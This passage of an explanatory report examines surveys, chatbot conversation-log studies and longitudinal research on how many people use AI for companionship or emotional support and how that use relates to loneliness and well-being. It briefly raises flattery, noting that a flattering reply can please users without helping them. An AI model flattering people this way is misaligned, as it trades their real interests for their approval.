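In the same survey of 5,119 adults, Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots "for emotional support or advice" and, separately, "for companionship". One in five users said yes to the first and 8% to the second, or 10% and 4% of all adults. Even the smaller share is more than ten million people. Only 3% of adults used Character.AI, so the number of people on companion apps is a poor estimate of how many use chatbots this way.

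Elon University in North Carolina found much more social and emotional use in the same country and year. According to *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of adult internet users have significant social or emotional interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT. Elon included people who confide in a chatbot, ask it about important decisions, rehearse a romantic or other encounter with it, or would be unhappy to lose it. A third of this group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the chatbot a friend. That is close to Pew's 10% for emotional support, although the questions differ.

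Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain before the trial they describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for "companionship, social interaction or emotional support" in the past year. General-purpose assistants were the most common choice, at 68%, compared with 5% for products made for companionship. The sample matched the census, but its members had signed up for a study in which many would talk to an AI every weekday for a month. People who dislike chatbots are less likely to volunteer for that, so the true shares for Britain could be lower.

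The highest figures come from young people. Gallup, a polling company, and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, respondents tended to rate the companionship as middling. Almost half of the Australians who had used AI this way called it high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles. In a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of young people in 11 countries said they have an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

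Common Sense Media, a US organisation that advises parents on technology, reported a share twice as high. It surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), and 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The survey described AI companions to respondents as digital friends or characters made for personal conversation. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,458 teenagers of the same ages, taken a few months later. Only 12% of them had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

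| Survey | Who answered | What counted | How often | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Emotional support or advice | "Ever use" | 10% |
| | | Companionship | "Ever use" | 4% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users | Significant social or emotional interactions | No set period | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | Past year | 33% |
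| | | | Weekly | 8% |
| | | | Daily | 4% |
| Gallup | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Use of AI as a companion | No set period | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 13 to 17 | Use of an AI companion | At least once | 72% |
| | | | At least a few times a month | 52% |
| | | | Daily | 13% |
| Pew, teenagers | US, ages 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | No set period | 12% |

### Why the answers run from 4% to 72%

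Much of the spread comes from how often people must use AI to be counted. Daily users are also weekly and yearly users, so the share can only fall as the question asks about more frequent use. Among the same respondents in the UK survey, it falls from 33% yearly to 8% weekly and 4% daily. Common Sense Media's figure falls from 72% to 13% in the same way. It is therefore accurate to say either that a third of British adults use AI for companionship or that more than nine in ten do not do so in a typical week.

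The two groups also account for very different shares of all conversations. If the 8% includes the 4%, then out of 100 British adults, four talk to a chatbot for company every day, four about once a week, and 25 less often, say six times a year. That makes 1,460 conversations a year for the daily users, 208 for the weekly users and 150 for the other 25. On these assumptions, 4% of adults have 80% of the conversations. If harm builds up with repeated use, the daily figure matters most, though it seldom appears in headlines.

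Wording explains most of the remaining differences between surveys. Pew and Elon University both surveyed American adults in 2026, so age and country cannot explain why Pew found 10% and Elon 27%. Elon's category is much wider, and may include a person who asks ChatGPT whether to change jobs without seeking comfort. In Pew's survey, the share who used chatbots for "companionship" was less than half the share who used them for "emotional support or advice". People may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they turn to a chatbot for company, or may not think of asking it about a break-up as companionship.

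The gap between 72% and 12% among American teenagers also arises because Common Sense Media asked about a kind of product, while Pew asked about a purpose. Someone who has a cartoon character tell jokes has used an AI companion, but not for support. Common Sense Media also asked about purposes, and a third of its sample had used companions for social interaction or relationships, including conversation practice and role play. That share is well above Pew's figure, but it covers much more than support. Kirk and colleagues, who mention teenage use "as high as 70%" in their introduction, found far lower use among adults.

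The 33% figures from Gallup and the UK survey match by coincidence. Gallup's covers young people in 16 countries, while the UK survey's covers adults of all ages in one country, where the young were more likely than the old to use AI this way. Gallup's figure is also easy to overstate. Gault's article first gives it as the share who "had an AI companion" and later as the share who used AI as one, which is a weaker claim because it would include a teenager who had tried it twice.

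The UK survey is the most informative of these on weekly use. Its 8% may be too high for the reason given above, so it is a reasonable upper estimate for regular companionship use among adults in Britain in 2025. The rate among teenagers is probably much higher.

### Do user counts overstate adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to measuring adoption by counting users. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that technologies change society when people build them into their work and institutions, which takes decades, and that occasional chatbot use is barely a start. As an example they cite *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, for which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024. Almost 40% had used generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images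 or other content. But the economists estimated that workers used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

Bick and colleagues had also compared generative AI with the personal computer. They found that the share of Americans using generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release was twice the share using a PC three years after the first mass-market model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores hours of use, and suggest that by that measure generative AI may even have spread more slowly. They add that a PC was expensive, while ChatGPT was free. A family that bought a computer in 1984 had presumably decided to use it.

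The objection was strong for 2024. Hours of use have since grown quickly from a low level, which weakens the objection but doesn't overturn it. The same economists later estimated that workers used generative AI for 4.1% of working hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. The second figure is more than two hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including the majority who did not use it at work.

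Pew's 2026 survey shows how often people use chatbots, though not for how long.

| How often | US adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 4% | 8% |
| Several times a day | 12% | 25% |
| About once a day | 8% | 16% |
| Several times a week | 10% | 20% |
| Less often | 15% | 31% |
| Never | 51% | – |

About half of the users, and a quarter of all adults, used a chatbot at least once a day, so most of the 49% had probably done more than try one. But nearly a third of users used one less than several times a week, and a daily user may ask only one question. Not all young people are heavy users either. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of the young people in Gallup's survey had used AI at most a few times in the past month. In Brazil, almost 40% used it daily, about twice the share in those three countries.

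OpenAI had over 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so about one user in 18 paid. This is weak evidence of shallow use, because a free account is enough for many people, and free users can be heavy users.

The amount of text that OpenAI's models process for other companies' software has grown faster than the number of people using ChatGPT. It rose from 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 to 6 billion in October 2025, according to Willison's notes, and to over 15 billion in early 2026. That is more than a 75-fold increase, while weekly ChatGPT users increased ninefold. This growth is evidence that businesses were building the models into their products, the kind of adoption Narayanan and Kapoor consider important. It doesn't measure how much time people spend using the models, because software can send requests without a person involved.

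How much the objection matters for risk depends on the kind of harm. The formula for harmful replies also includes the number of messages each person sends, so an estimate based on users alone can be wrong by a large factor. The argument about dependence relies even more on deep use. But for a flaw that affects everyone who opens ChatGPT in a given week, however briefly, the weekly count is the right measure.

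Working hours are also the wrong unit for measuring companionship. In August 2024, more people in the economists' survey had used generative AI outside work (33%) than at work (28%), and the estimate of hours excludes all use outside work. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes during a personal crisis adds almost nothing to total hours, but the quality of the replies may matter more then than in a hundred hours of office work.

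## Conversation logs and what people do with chatbots

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Conversation logs, the stored records of what users and a chatbot wrote to each other, avoid both problems. But only the company that runs a chatbot has its full logs, which are too private and too large for people to read. Companies therefore use automated classifiers, usually language models, to sort the conversations, and publish only the totals. In the largest study of ChatGPT, about one message in 40 concerned relationships, personal reflection, games or role play. This conflicts less than it seems to with a widely quoted ranking from the same year, which put therapy and companionship first among all uses of AI.

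### How OpenAI sorted a million messages

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues randomly selected one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations dating from May 2024 to June 2025. A program removed names and other personal details. A language model then categorized each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. For example, "10 more" is a request for ideas if the user has just asked for things to do with teenagers, but its meaning is unclear without that earlier message.

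The sample leaves out several groups:

- users who gave their age as under 18
- business, enterprise and education accounts
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- deleted conversations, and accounts that were closed or banned

The researchers did not read any of the messages. They checked the classifiers by comparing the classifiers' labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and found a high correlation. They had to assume that the classifiers work as well on ordinary users' ChatGPT messages, since testing this would have meant reading private messages.

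### Why the share of work fell

One classifier labeled messages by whether they were likely to be part of paid work. It counted "Rewrite this HR complaint" as work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as non-work. Homework presumably also counted as non-work, so that category is much wider than leisure.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
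| Non-work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| All | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

The share of non-work messages rose mostly because existing users changed their habits, and less because new users came for personal reasons. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they had signed up. Newer users sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the share among the earliest users rose almost as much as the overall share.

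According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task, although this count includes every kind a person has ever tried, so it cannot fall.

Some users may have moved their work to other accounts or tools. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) points out that people who used personal accounts for work often persuaded their employers to buy business accounts, which the study excludes. Their personal accounts would then look less work-related even if they were using ChatGPT more at work. Chatterji and colleagues similarly suggest that technical help dropped because programmers had moved to specialised coding tools. The fall in the work share is therefore good evidence about personal accounts, but not about AI use as a whole.

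OpenAI now publishes a regular successor to these figures, *Signals individual data* (2026), based on a sample of 100,000 messages a month. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests in this series, which runs from July 2024 to September 2026. The earlier study also found a decline in work's share, but at different levels. Joining the two series would make that share appear to have recovered since June 2025, but the difference may come entirely from the methods.

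### Advice, writing and looking things up

Another classifier sorted the messages into 24 categories, which the researchers combined into seven topics. The five largest named topics were these:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia, mainly images | 2% | 7% |

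Practical guidance is advice fitted to the user, such as a personal training plan for a runner. Seeking information means asking for facts that are the same for everyone, such as the Boston Marathon's qualifying times. About a tenth of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching. This partly reflects the users' ages, since people aged 18 to 25 wrote 46% of the messages from users who had given their age.

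Advice was still the most common topic in autumn 2026, at 28.1% of requests, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Coding help made up 4.6%. Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) puts information seeking at about a fifth, about the same share as writing.

### Fifty million personal messages a day

In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role play. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so about 50 million a day were about relationships and personal reflection. If one in a million of those received a seriously harmful reply, there would be about 50 such replies a day.

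The figure of 50 million is approximate and could be too low for three reasons. First, the 1.9% is an average over 13 months, and the wider topic it belongs to was growing.

Second, the researchers took one message from each conversation, however long it was, and then adjusted the results for the total number of messages each day. If personal conversations are twice as long as others, the 1.9% of conversations that are personal would contain 3.7% of messages, or nearly 100 million a day.

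Third, the conversations left out may be more personal than the rest. The data exclude teenagers, and users may be especially likely to delete a conversation about a break-up. If the missing messages made up a fifth of the total and 6% of them were personal, the overall share of personal messages would rise from 1.9% to 2.7%, which still would not make personal conversation one of ChatGPT's main uses.

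A separate classifier sorted messages by what the user wanted. It labelled 49% as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking for a task to be done, and 11% as "expressing", meaning neither. The "expressing" share grew from under 8% in July 2024 to 13.8% in late June 2025. It is several times larger than the share on personal topics, but it is a poor measure of emotional use because it presumably includes a plain "thanks" as well as confessions.

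The researchers also looked for signs of satisfaction in users' next messages. Self-expression, the topic that covers personal reflection, role play and small talk, did best, with more than seven good interactions for every bad one, compared with fewer than three for technical help. People evidently like these conversations, but a flattering reply can please users without helping them.

### The public logs from 2023

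The classified ChatGPT sample begins in May 2024, so it has no conversations from the first year and a half. Two public collections cover part of that gap.

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. They offered it on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. The collection has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, fewer than half of them in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Its users had found a developers' website and did not mind strangers reading what they wrote. Some may have come because GPT-4 was free there, while ChatGPT charged for it.

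A few people with unusual habits can also distort a collection like this. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring the logs, found a distinct group of WildChat conversations devoted to writing instructions for the image generator Midjourney. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used a later, larger version of WildChat, removed 677,000 conversations from just 3,099 internet addresses, an average of 218 each. It also dropped everything after August 2024 to avoid huge spikes in traffic, much of which was not real conversation.

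The second collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), contains a million conversations that people had with 25 models from April to August 2023. They come from a demonstration page for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare different models' answers. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users test the models and often begin with hostile or sexual prompts. The English conversations contain only about two user messages each, which is more typical of a quick test than of companionship. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) notes that when the collection's creators grouped the opening prompts into 20 topics, one was sexual role play and another was database queries.

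Both collections come mainly from curious, technically minded people who were willing to try an unfamiliar website. They show that people were already using general-purpose models for sexual role play in 2023, but not how common this was among ordinary ChatGPT users. Their main advantage is that anyone can read the conversations and check a classifier's labels. OpenAI and Anthropic both used WildChat to test their methods.

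### Support and companionship on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examines emotional conversations. It started with about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025, all from free and Pro accounts, which are open only to adults. A classifier first removed requests for content, such as cover letters and short stories. A second classifier then selected conversations that Anthropic calls "affective", meaning that they met an emotional or psychological need. These included relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role play.

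The classifiers found 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most were about relationship advice or coaching. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role play less than 0.1%.

Sorting such conversations is difficult even for people. Someone with trouble at work may ask how to handle a colleague, how to get promoted and how to cope with burnout, all in one conversation. Anthropic therefore allowed several labels for each conversation. In a check on 100 conversations, human labels for conversation type matched the classifier's 84% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). Even a low error rate can greatly distort the figure for a rare category. If the classifier mislabelled one ordinary conversation in 100 as affective, about a third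 of the 2.9% labelled affective would be mistakes. Any affective conversations it missed would make the figure too low.

Anthropic also tested whether its categories were too narrow. It used a classifier to identify conversations in a separate sample that were emotionally important to the user, and 14% of these fell outside the affective categories. Those outside were often about medical questions, dreams or poems. This test also excluded requests for content, so it could not detect emotion in a conversation about drafting a work document.

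Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. Anthropic cautions that this may only reflect how conversations normally go, since people describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later. Some long counselling or coaching conversations turned into companionship. The study did not follow individual users, so it can't show how many came to rely on Claude.

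The figure for role play is low partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role play and bans sexually explicit content. Claude also attracts more programmers than ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study in which 33% of work-related conversations were about coding, compared with 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages.

People also use chatbots differently on different devices. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025) analysed summaries of 37.5 million conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. GeekWire reports that people on computers mostly asked about work and technical matters during business hours, while on phones health was the leading subject at all hours. Microsoft has since studied health use separately in over 500,000 conversations from January 2026, using a method described by Richardson, Schoenegger and colleagues (2026). OpenAI's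 classifier puts health questions under practical guidance, so a frightened person's question about a lump would not count towards the 1.9%.

### How therapy came first in a ranking

Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, collects what people write about AI on public forums and sorts their accounts into more than 100 uses. *Artificial Intimacy* (2025), a commentary on the results, reports that therapy and companionship rose from second place to first in his 2025 ranking, which drew on Reddit, Quora and online articles.

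The use he ranked first made up only about 4% of his data. Its rank depends heavily on how finely he divided the list. At least 20 of his top 100 uses were kinds of writing, and they might well have come first if he had counted them as a single category. OpenAI's researchers combined all kinds of writing into one topic, which is one reason writing ranks so high in their study.

Online posts are also a poor sample of everyday use, because people write about experiences that moved or upset them and rarely about routine tasks like correcting punctuation. Chatterji and colleagues think the ranking is probably unrepresentative for this reason. Zao-Sanders replies that people discuss intimate uses more freely under an alias, and that forums can reveal rare but serious experiences that don't show up in company totals. He also argues that his 4% is not far from OpenAI's 1.9%, but the first figure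 is a share of accounts posted online and the second a share of messages, so they could be close by accident. His method is better for finding out what people do with chatbots than for measuring how often they do it.

### Why logs and surveys disagree

Each company's logs cover only its own product, so the studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot miss companion apps such as Character.AI. Some Character.AI users have donated their chats to researchers. Surveys cover any chatbot a person uses, and can also include teenagers, whom the ChatGPT and Claude studies leave out.

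Emotional talk inside practical requests widens the gap. Shi and colleagues describe a worker who asks for help with a tense email and starts venting about a colleague. OpenAI's classifier assigns each message to one topic and could easily put this one under writing. Anthropic's first filter might remove the whole conversation as a work document. Yet the worker could truthfully tell a pollster that a chatbot had given them emotional support. Shi and colleagues argue that such support commonly begins this way, but part of their evidence comes from posts in a Reddit community for AI companions, a sample with the same weakness as Zao-Sanders's. Nobody knows how much emotional talk the logs miss.

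The largest difference between surveys and conversation logs is probably that surveys count people, while logs count messages or conversations. Shi and colleagues cite a US survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that put it at about 3% of interactions. Both figures can be true. For example, if 100 people each have ten conversations a week, and 25 of them use one of those conversations for emotional support, then 25% of users seek support but only 2.5% of conversations (25 of 1,000) involve it.

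A share of messages is also a poor guide to how many people are involved. In July 2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, and the 1.9% that were personal come to about 340 million. They could come from 70 million people who each write about five personal messages a week, or from 7 million who each write seven a day. The first group would be using ChatGPT for occasional advice, while many in the second might have made it their main confidant.

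## Observational studies of companionship and well-being

People who use chatbots for company report lower well-being, on average, than people who use them for other reasons. This evidence comes from observational studies, which measure what people already do instead of assigning them to do it. Lonely and unhappy people are more likely to look for company to begin with, so the difference does not show that chatbots harm them. Studies that follow the same people for a year give fairly good evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots, and weaker evidence that talking to chatbots then makes people lonelier.

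### How a gap can appear without harm

Suppose that 20 of every 100 adults are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely but only 5% of the others talk to a chatbot for company. Six of the ten users are then lonely, compared with 14 of the 90 non-users. Loneliness is almost four times as common among users (60%) as among non-users (16%), even though the chatbot has had no effect on anyone. If it ended loneliness for a third of its lonely users, 40% of users would still be lonely, and a survey would still make it look harmful.

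Researchers call this selection, meaning that the people who take up a habit already differed from everyone else. A related problem is reverse causation, where the supposed effect comes first, as when someone becomes depressed and then starts confiding in a chatbot. A separate event can also cause both the unhappiness and the chatbot use. A divorce, for example, can leave a person unhappy and also alone in the evenings, with more time to talk to a chatbot. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing people of the same age or with the same number of friends, but they can only match people on characteristics they have measured.

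### What Character.AI users said and what their chats contained

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. *Nature Human Behaviour* has since published the study. Each participant's well-being score was the average of their ratings of six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. A smaller group of 237 also donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages.

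The researchers identified companionship use in three ways, and each gave a very different share of users.

| Sign of companionship use | Share of people | Link with well-being (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main purpose | 11.8% | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| Described the chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
| Had at least one companionship conversation among their donated chats | 92.9% | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) |

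The last coefficient compares people by the proportion of their sessions that involved companionship, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. All three estimates control for age, gender, relationship status, length of use and intensity of use. The gap of 0.48 is about the same as the gap of 0.47 between single people and people in a relationship in the same analysis.

Part of the difference between 11.8% and 92.9% comes from what each figure counts. The survey let participants choose only one main purpose, though many had several, so it misses many people who sometimes use Character.AI for company. In the chat records, a single conversation was enough to count, and the higher figure probably includes some people who only enjoy the fiction. Among donors who had named entertainment as their main purpose, 80% had conversations involving emotional support and 79% had romantic ones.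 Some of them were probably lonely, and others were writing a love story with a fictional character. The chat figure also covers only the conversations that participants chose to donate.

People with more friends and relatives to confide in were slightly less likely to choose companionship as their main purpose, by about three percentage points for a typical difference in network size (coefficient −0.03, 95% interval −0.05 to −0.01). Network size was much more strongly linked to well-being, at about 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for it, the companionship coefficient shrank from −0.48 to −0.22, with an interval that almost reached zero. That analysis also left out intensity of use, so network size explains only part of the drop. Still, the estimate depends on what the researchers hold constant, and they had no measure of earlier depression or a recent bereavement.

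Among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship, more intensive users reported higher well-being. Companionship users' well-being barely varied with intensity (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so the gap between them and other users was wider among heavy users.

Companionship users who told chatbots more about themselves did report lower well-being than those who told them less. Reverse causation probably explains part of this, since 61% of the most revealing conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, and many of these troubles presumably began before the conversation. Neither this pattern nor the previous one was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead of their stated purpose for using them.

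Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than the paper. It quotes Diyi Yang, who heads the lab behind the study, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The study measured each person's well-being only once, so it cannot show that anyone became lonelier. Its results do count against the hope that companion chatbots make up for missing friends, because the well-being gap between people with few confidants and people with many was about as wide among companionship users as among everyone else.

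A smaller survey fits the view that the user's circumstances matter more than the amount of use. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use were better predictors.

### A small group of heavy emotional users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey with logs, which can show how emotional use is spread among people. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers on over three million conversations to look for signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, affection, requests for support and pet names. They focused on ChatGPT's voice mode, where most of these signs were three to ten times as common as in text.

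The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The 4,076 survey responses from the two groups were broadly similar. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The groups differed more in the logs, where power users were more than twice as likely to have conversations with some of the signs.

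Emotional use was unevenly distributed even among the power users. In a group of about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most people showed a given sign of emotional use in under 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. The previous section left open whether ChatGPT's personal messages come from many occasional users or a few who write every day. This result favours the few daily writers, although people who talk to ChatGPT for hours are not typical of its users.

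The team could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support more often, so the classifiers were detecting something users recognised. But the survey questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, and the answers cannot show whether the heavy emotional users were unhappy. Over three months, most power users had emotional conversations at the same rate or less often, while a small minority had them more often. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the increases.

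*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the accompanying four-week trial, in which participants who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of ChatGPT, but participants chose how long to use it beyond a daily minimum. The link between time spent and loneliness is therefore observational, even though it comes from an experiment, and lonelier people may have chosen to use ChatGPT for longer.

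### Following the same people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly shows which change came first. It also lets researchers compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, which removes much of the influence of lasting traits such as shyness.

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

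| Measure of loneliness | Lonelier people later used chatbots more | People who used chatbots more later felt lonelier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (a broader scale) | Yes | No significant effect |

Loneliness preceded greater use on both measures, so selection clearly explains part of the association, but evidence for harm appeared on only one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so she would expect chatbots to affect passing feelings of isolation first. That is plausible, but so is a chance result on a single question. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

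They also asked about break-ups, moves and other major events, and found that these did not lead to more chatbot use, so such events are less likely to explain the results. Gradual changes still could. Worsening depression, for example, might lead to late-night conversations with a chatbot months before it leads to a feeling of isolation. Surveys four months apart can also miss effects that appear and fade within days.

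The subtitle of *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) links continued use to lower well-being by way of less contact with other people, but the study's evidence of harm is weaker than that suggests. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, probably including many from their earlier study, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Use at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being (coefficients of −0.03 or −0.04) once the researchers accounted for well-being at the start and use at the end.

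The researchers did find small indirect links. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who did had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which was also associated with lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being, so even with a year between surveys, the data don't show whether chatbots replaced friends or people with little company turned to chatbots.

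Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Nearly 63% of participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who had used chatbots most intensively and those with higher well-being at the start were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for such differences, but the correction cannot show what happened to the missing people.

In the follow-up survey, 217 of the 331 people still using chatbots described their use in terms of companionship, up from 173 of the same people in the first survey. People who began with intensive use also reported more companionship use later, whatever their original purpose. Some users therefore come to use chatbots for companionship after signing up for other reasons, and a survey that asks only why they signed up will miss this change.

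Another approach is to match users with similar non-users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) estimated how likely people were to become users, then compared how language changed over time among users and non-users with similar likelihoods. Users of AI companions wrote more about emotions and other people than the comparison group did, but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching accounts for selection better than a simple comparison does, but an unrecorded crisis could still have led people both to use a companion app and to express more loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

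*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis that found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions across 21 papers. A meta-analysis pools results statistically, which gives a more precise estimate but does not remove any bias the studies share.

### Early signs of problematic use

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, studied a possible sign of trouble other than lower well-being, which is AI use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. In August 2024, 114 US adults answered questions about whether they used AI for practical help, entertainment, company or escape from problems. A year later, the same people answered questions about signs of problematic use, such as preoccupation, lost sleep and hiding their use from others.

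All four motives predicted more problematic use. On a scale from 1 to 5, problematic use scores were 0.33 points higher for each standard deviation increase in seeking company, 0.31 for escape, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical help. The sample was too small to show that any motive mattered more than the others. Loneliness at the start did not predict problematic use, but people with more problematic use were lonelier at the end.

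Suh and colleagues found that using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for more of the link than frequency of use did, even among people who had come for practical help. However, the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, with questionnaires that overlap. One covers using AI to manage feelings, and the other comes from a scale that counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of a problem. This overlap may explain some of the strong correlation between the two measures (0.69).

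The study also provides little evidence about severe problems. The average score was 1.62, only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3, and nobody reached 4. Of the 35 people who did not return for the follow-up, 74% had reported a mental-health condition at the start, compared with 47% of those who returned. The researchers measured problematic use only once, so they can't tell whether it grew during the year or was already present in 2024. A high motivation score is therefore a possible warning sign, but it has not been shown to cause problematic use.

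### Attachment and addiction

These studies cannot support terms as strong as "attachment" and "addiction". A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against stricter psychological definitions. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

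In psychology, a person with an attachment bond to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore, and suffers when separated from them. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough. Addiction means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, and continuing despite real harm, so heavy use or a habit of seeking reassurance is not enough either. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika, and 90% of them felt moderate to high social support from it. This is evidence that they found comfort in Replika, but not that they were attached or addicted to it.

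The review's original search records did not survive, and its authors describe their set of studies as incomplete. It covers work up to 2025 and combines a few studies of very different technologies, from care robots to modern chatbots. The lack of proof in these studies also doesn't show that nobody becomes addicted, especially if few of them measured loss of control or lasting harm.

Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions about the quality of the research. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated the evidence as weaker in 16 of 22 empirical studies and moderate in the other six. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some questionnaires on "AI dependence" may mix emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who struggles to work without a chatbot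 could therefore score high without any emotional attachment to it.

Chatbot use can be harmful without meeting the definition of an addiction. Someone who gradually sees friends less often because a chatbot is easier company may become lonelier, even if they could stop using it at any time.

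## Trials of companionship and flattery

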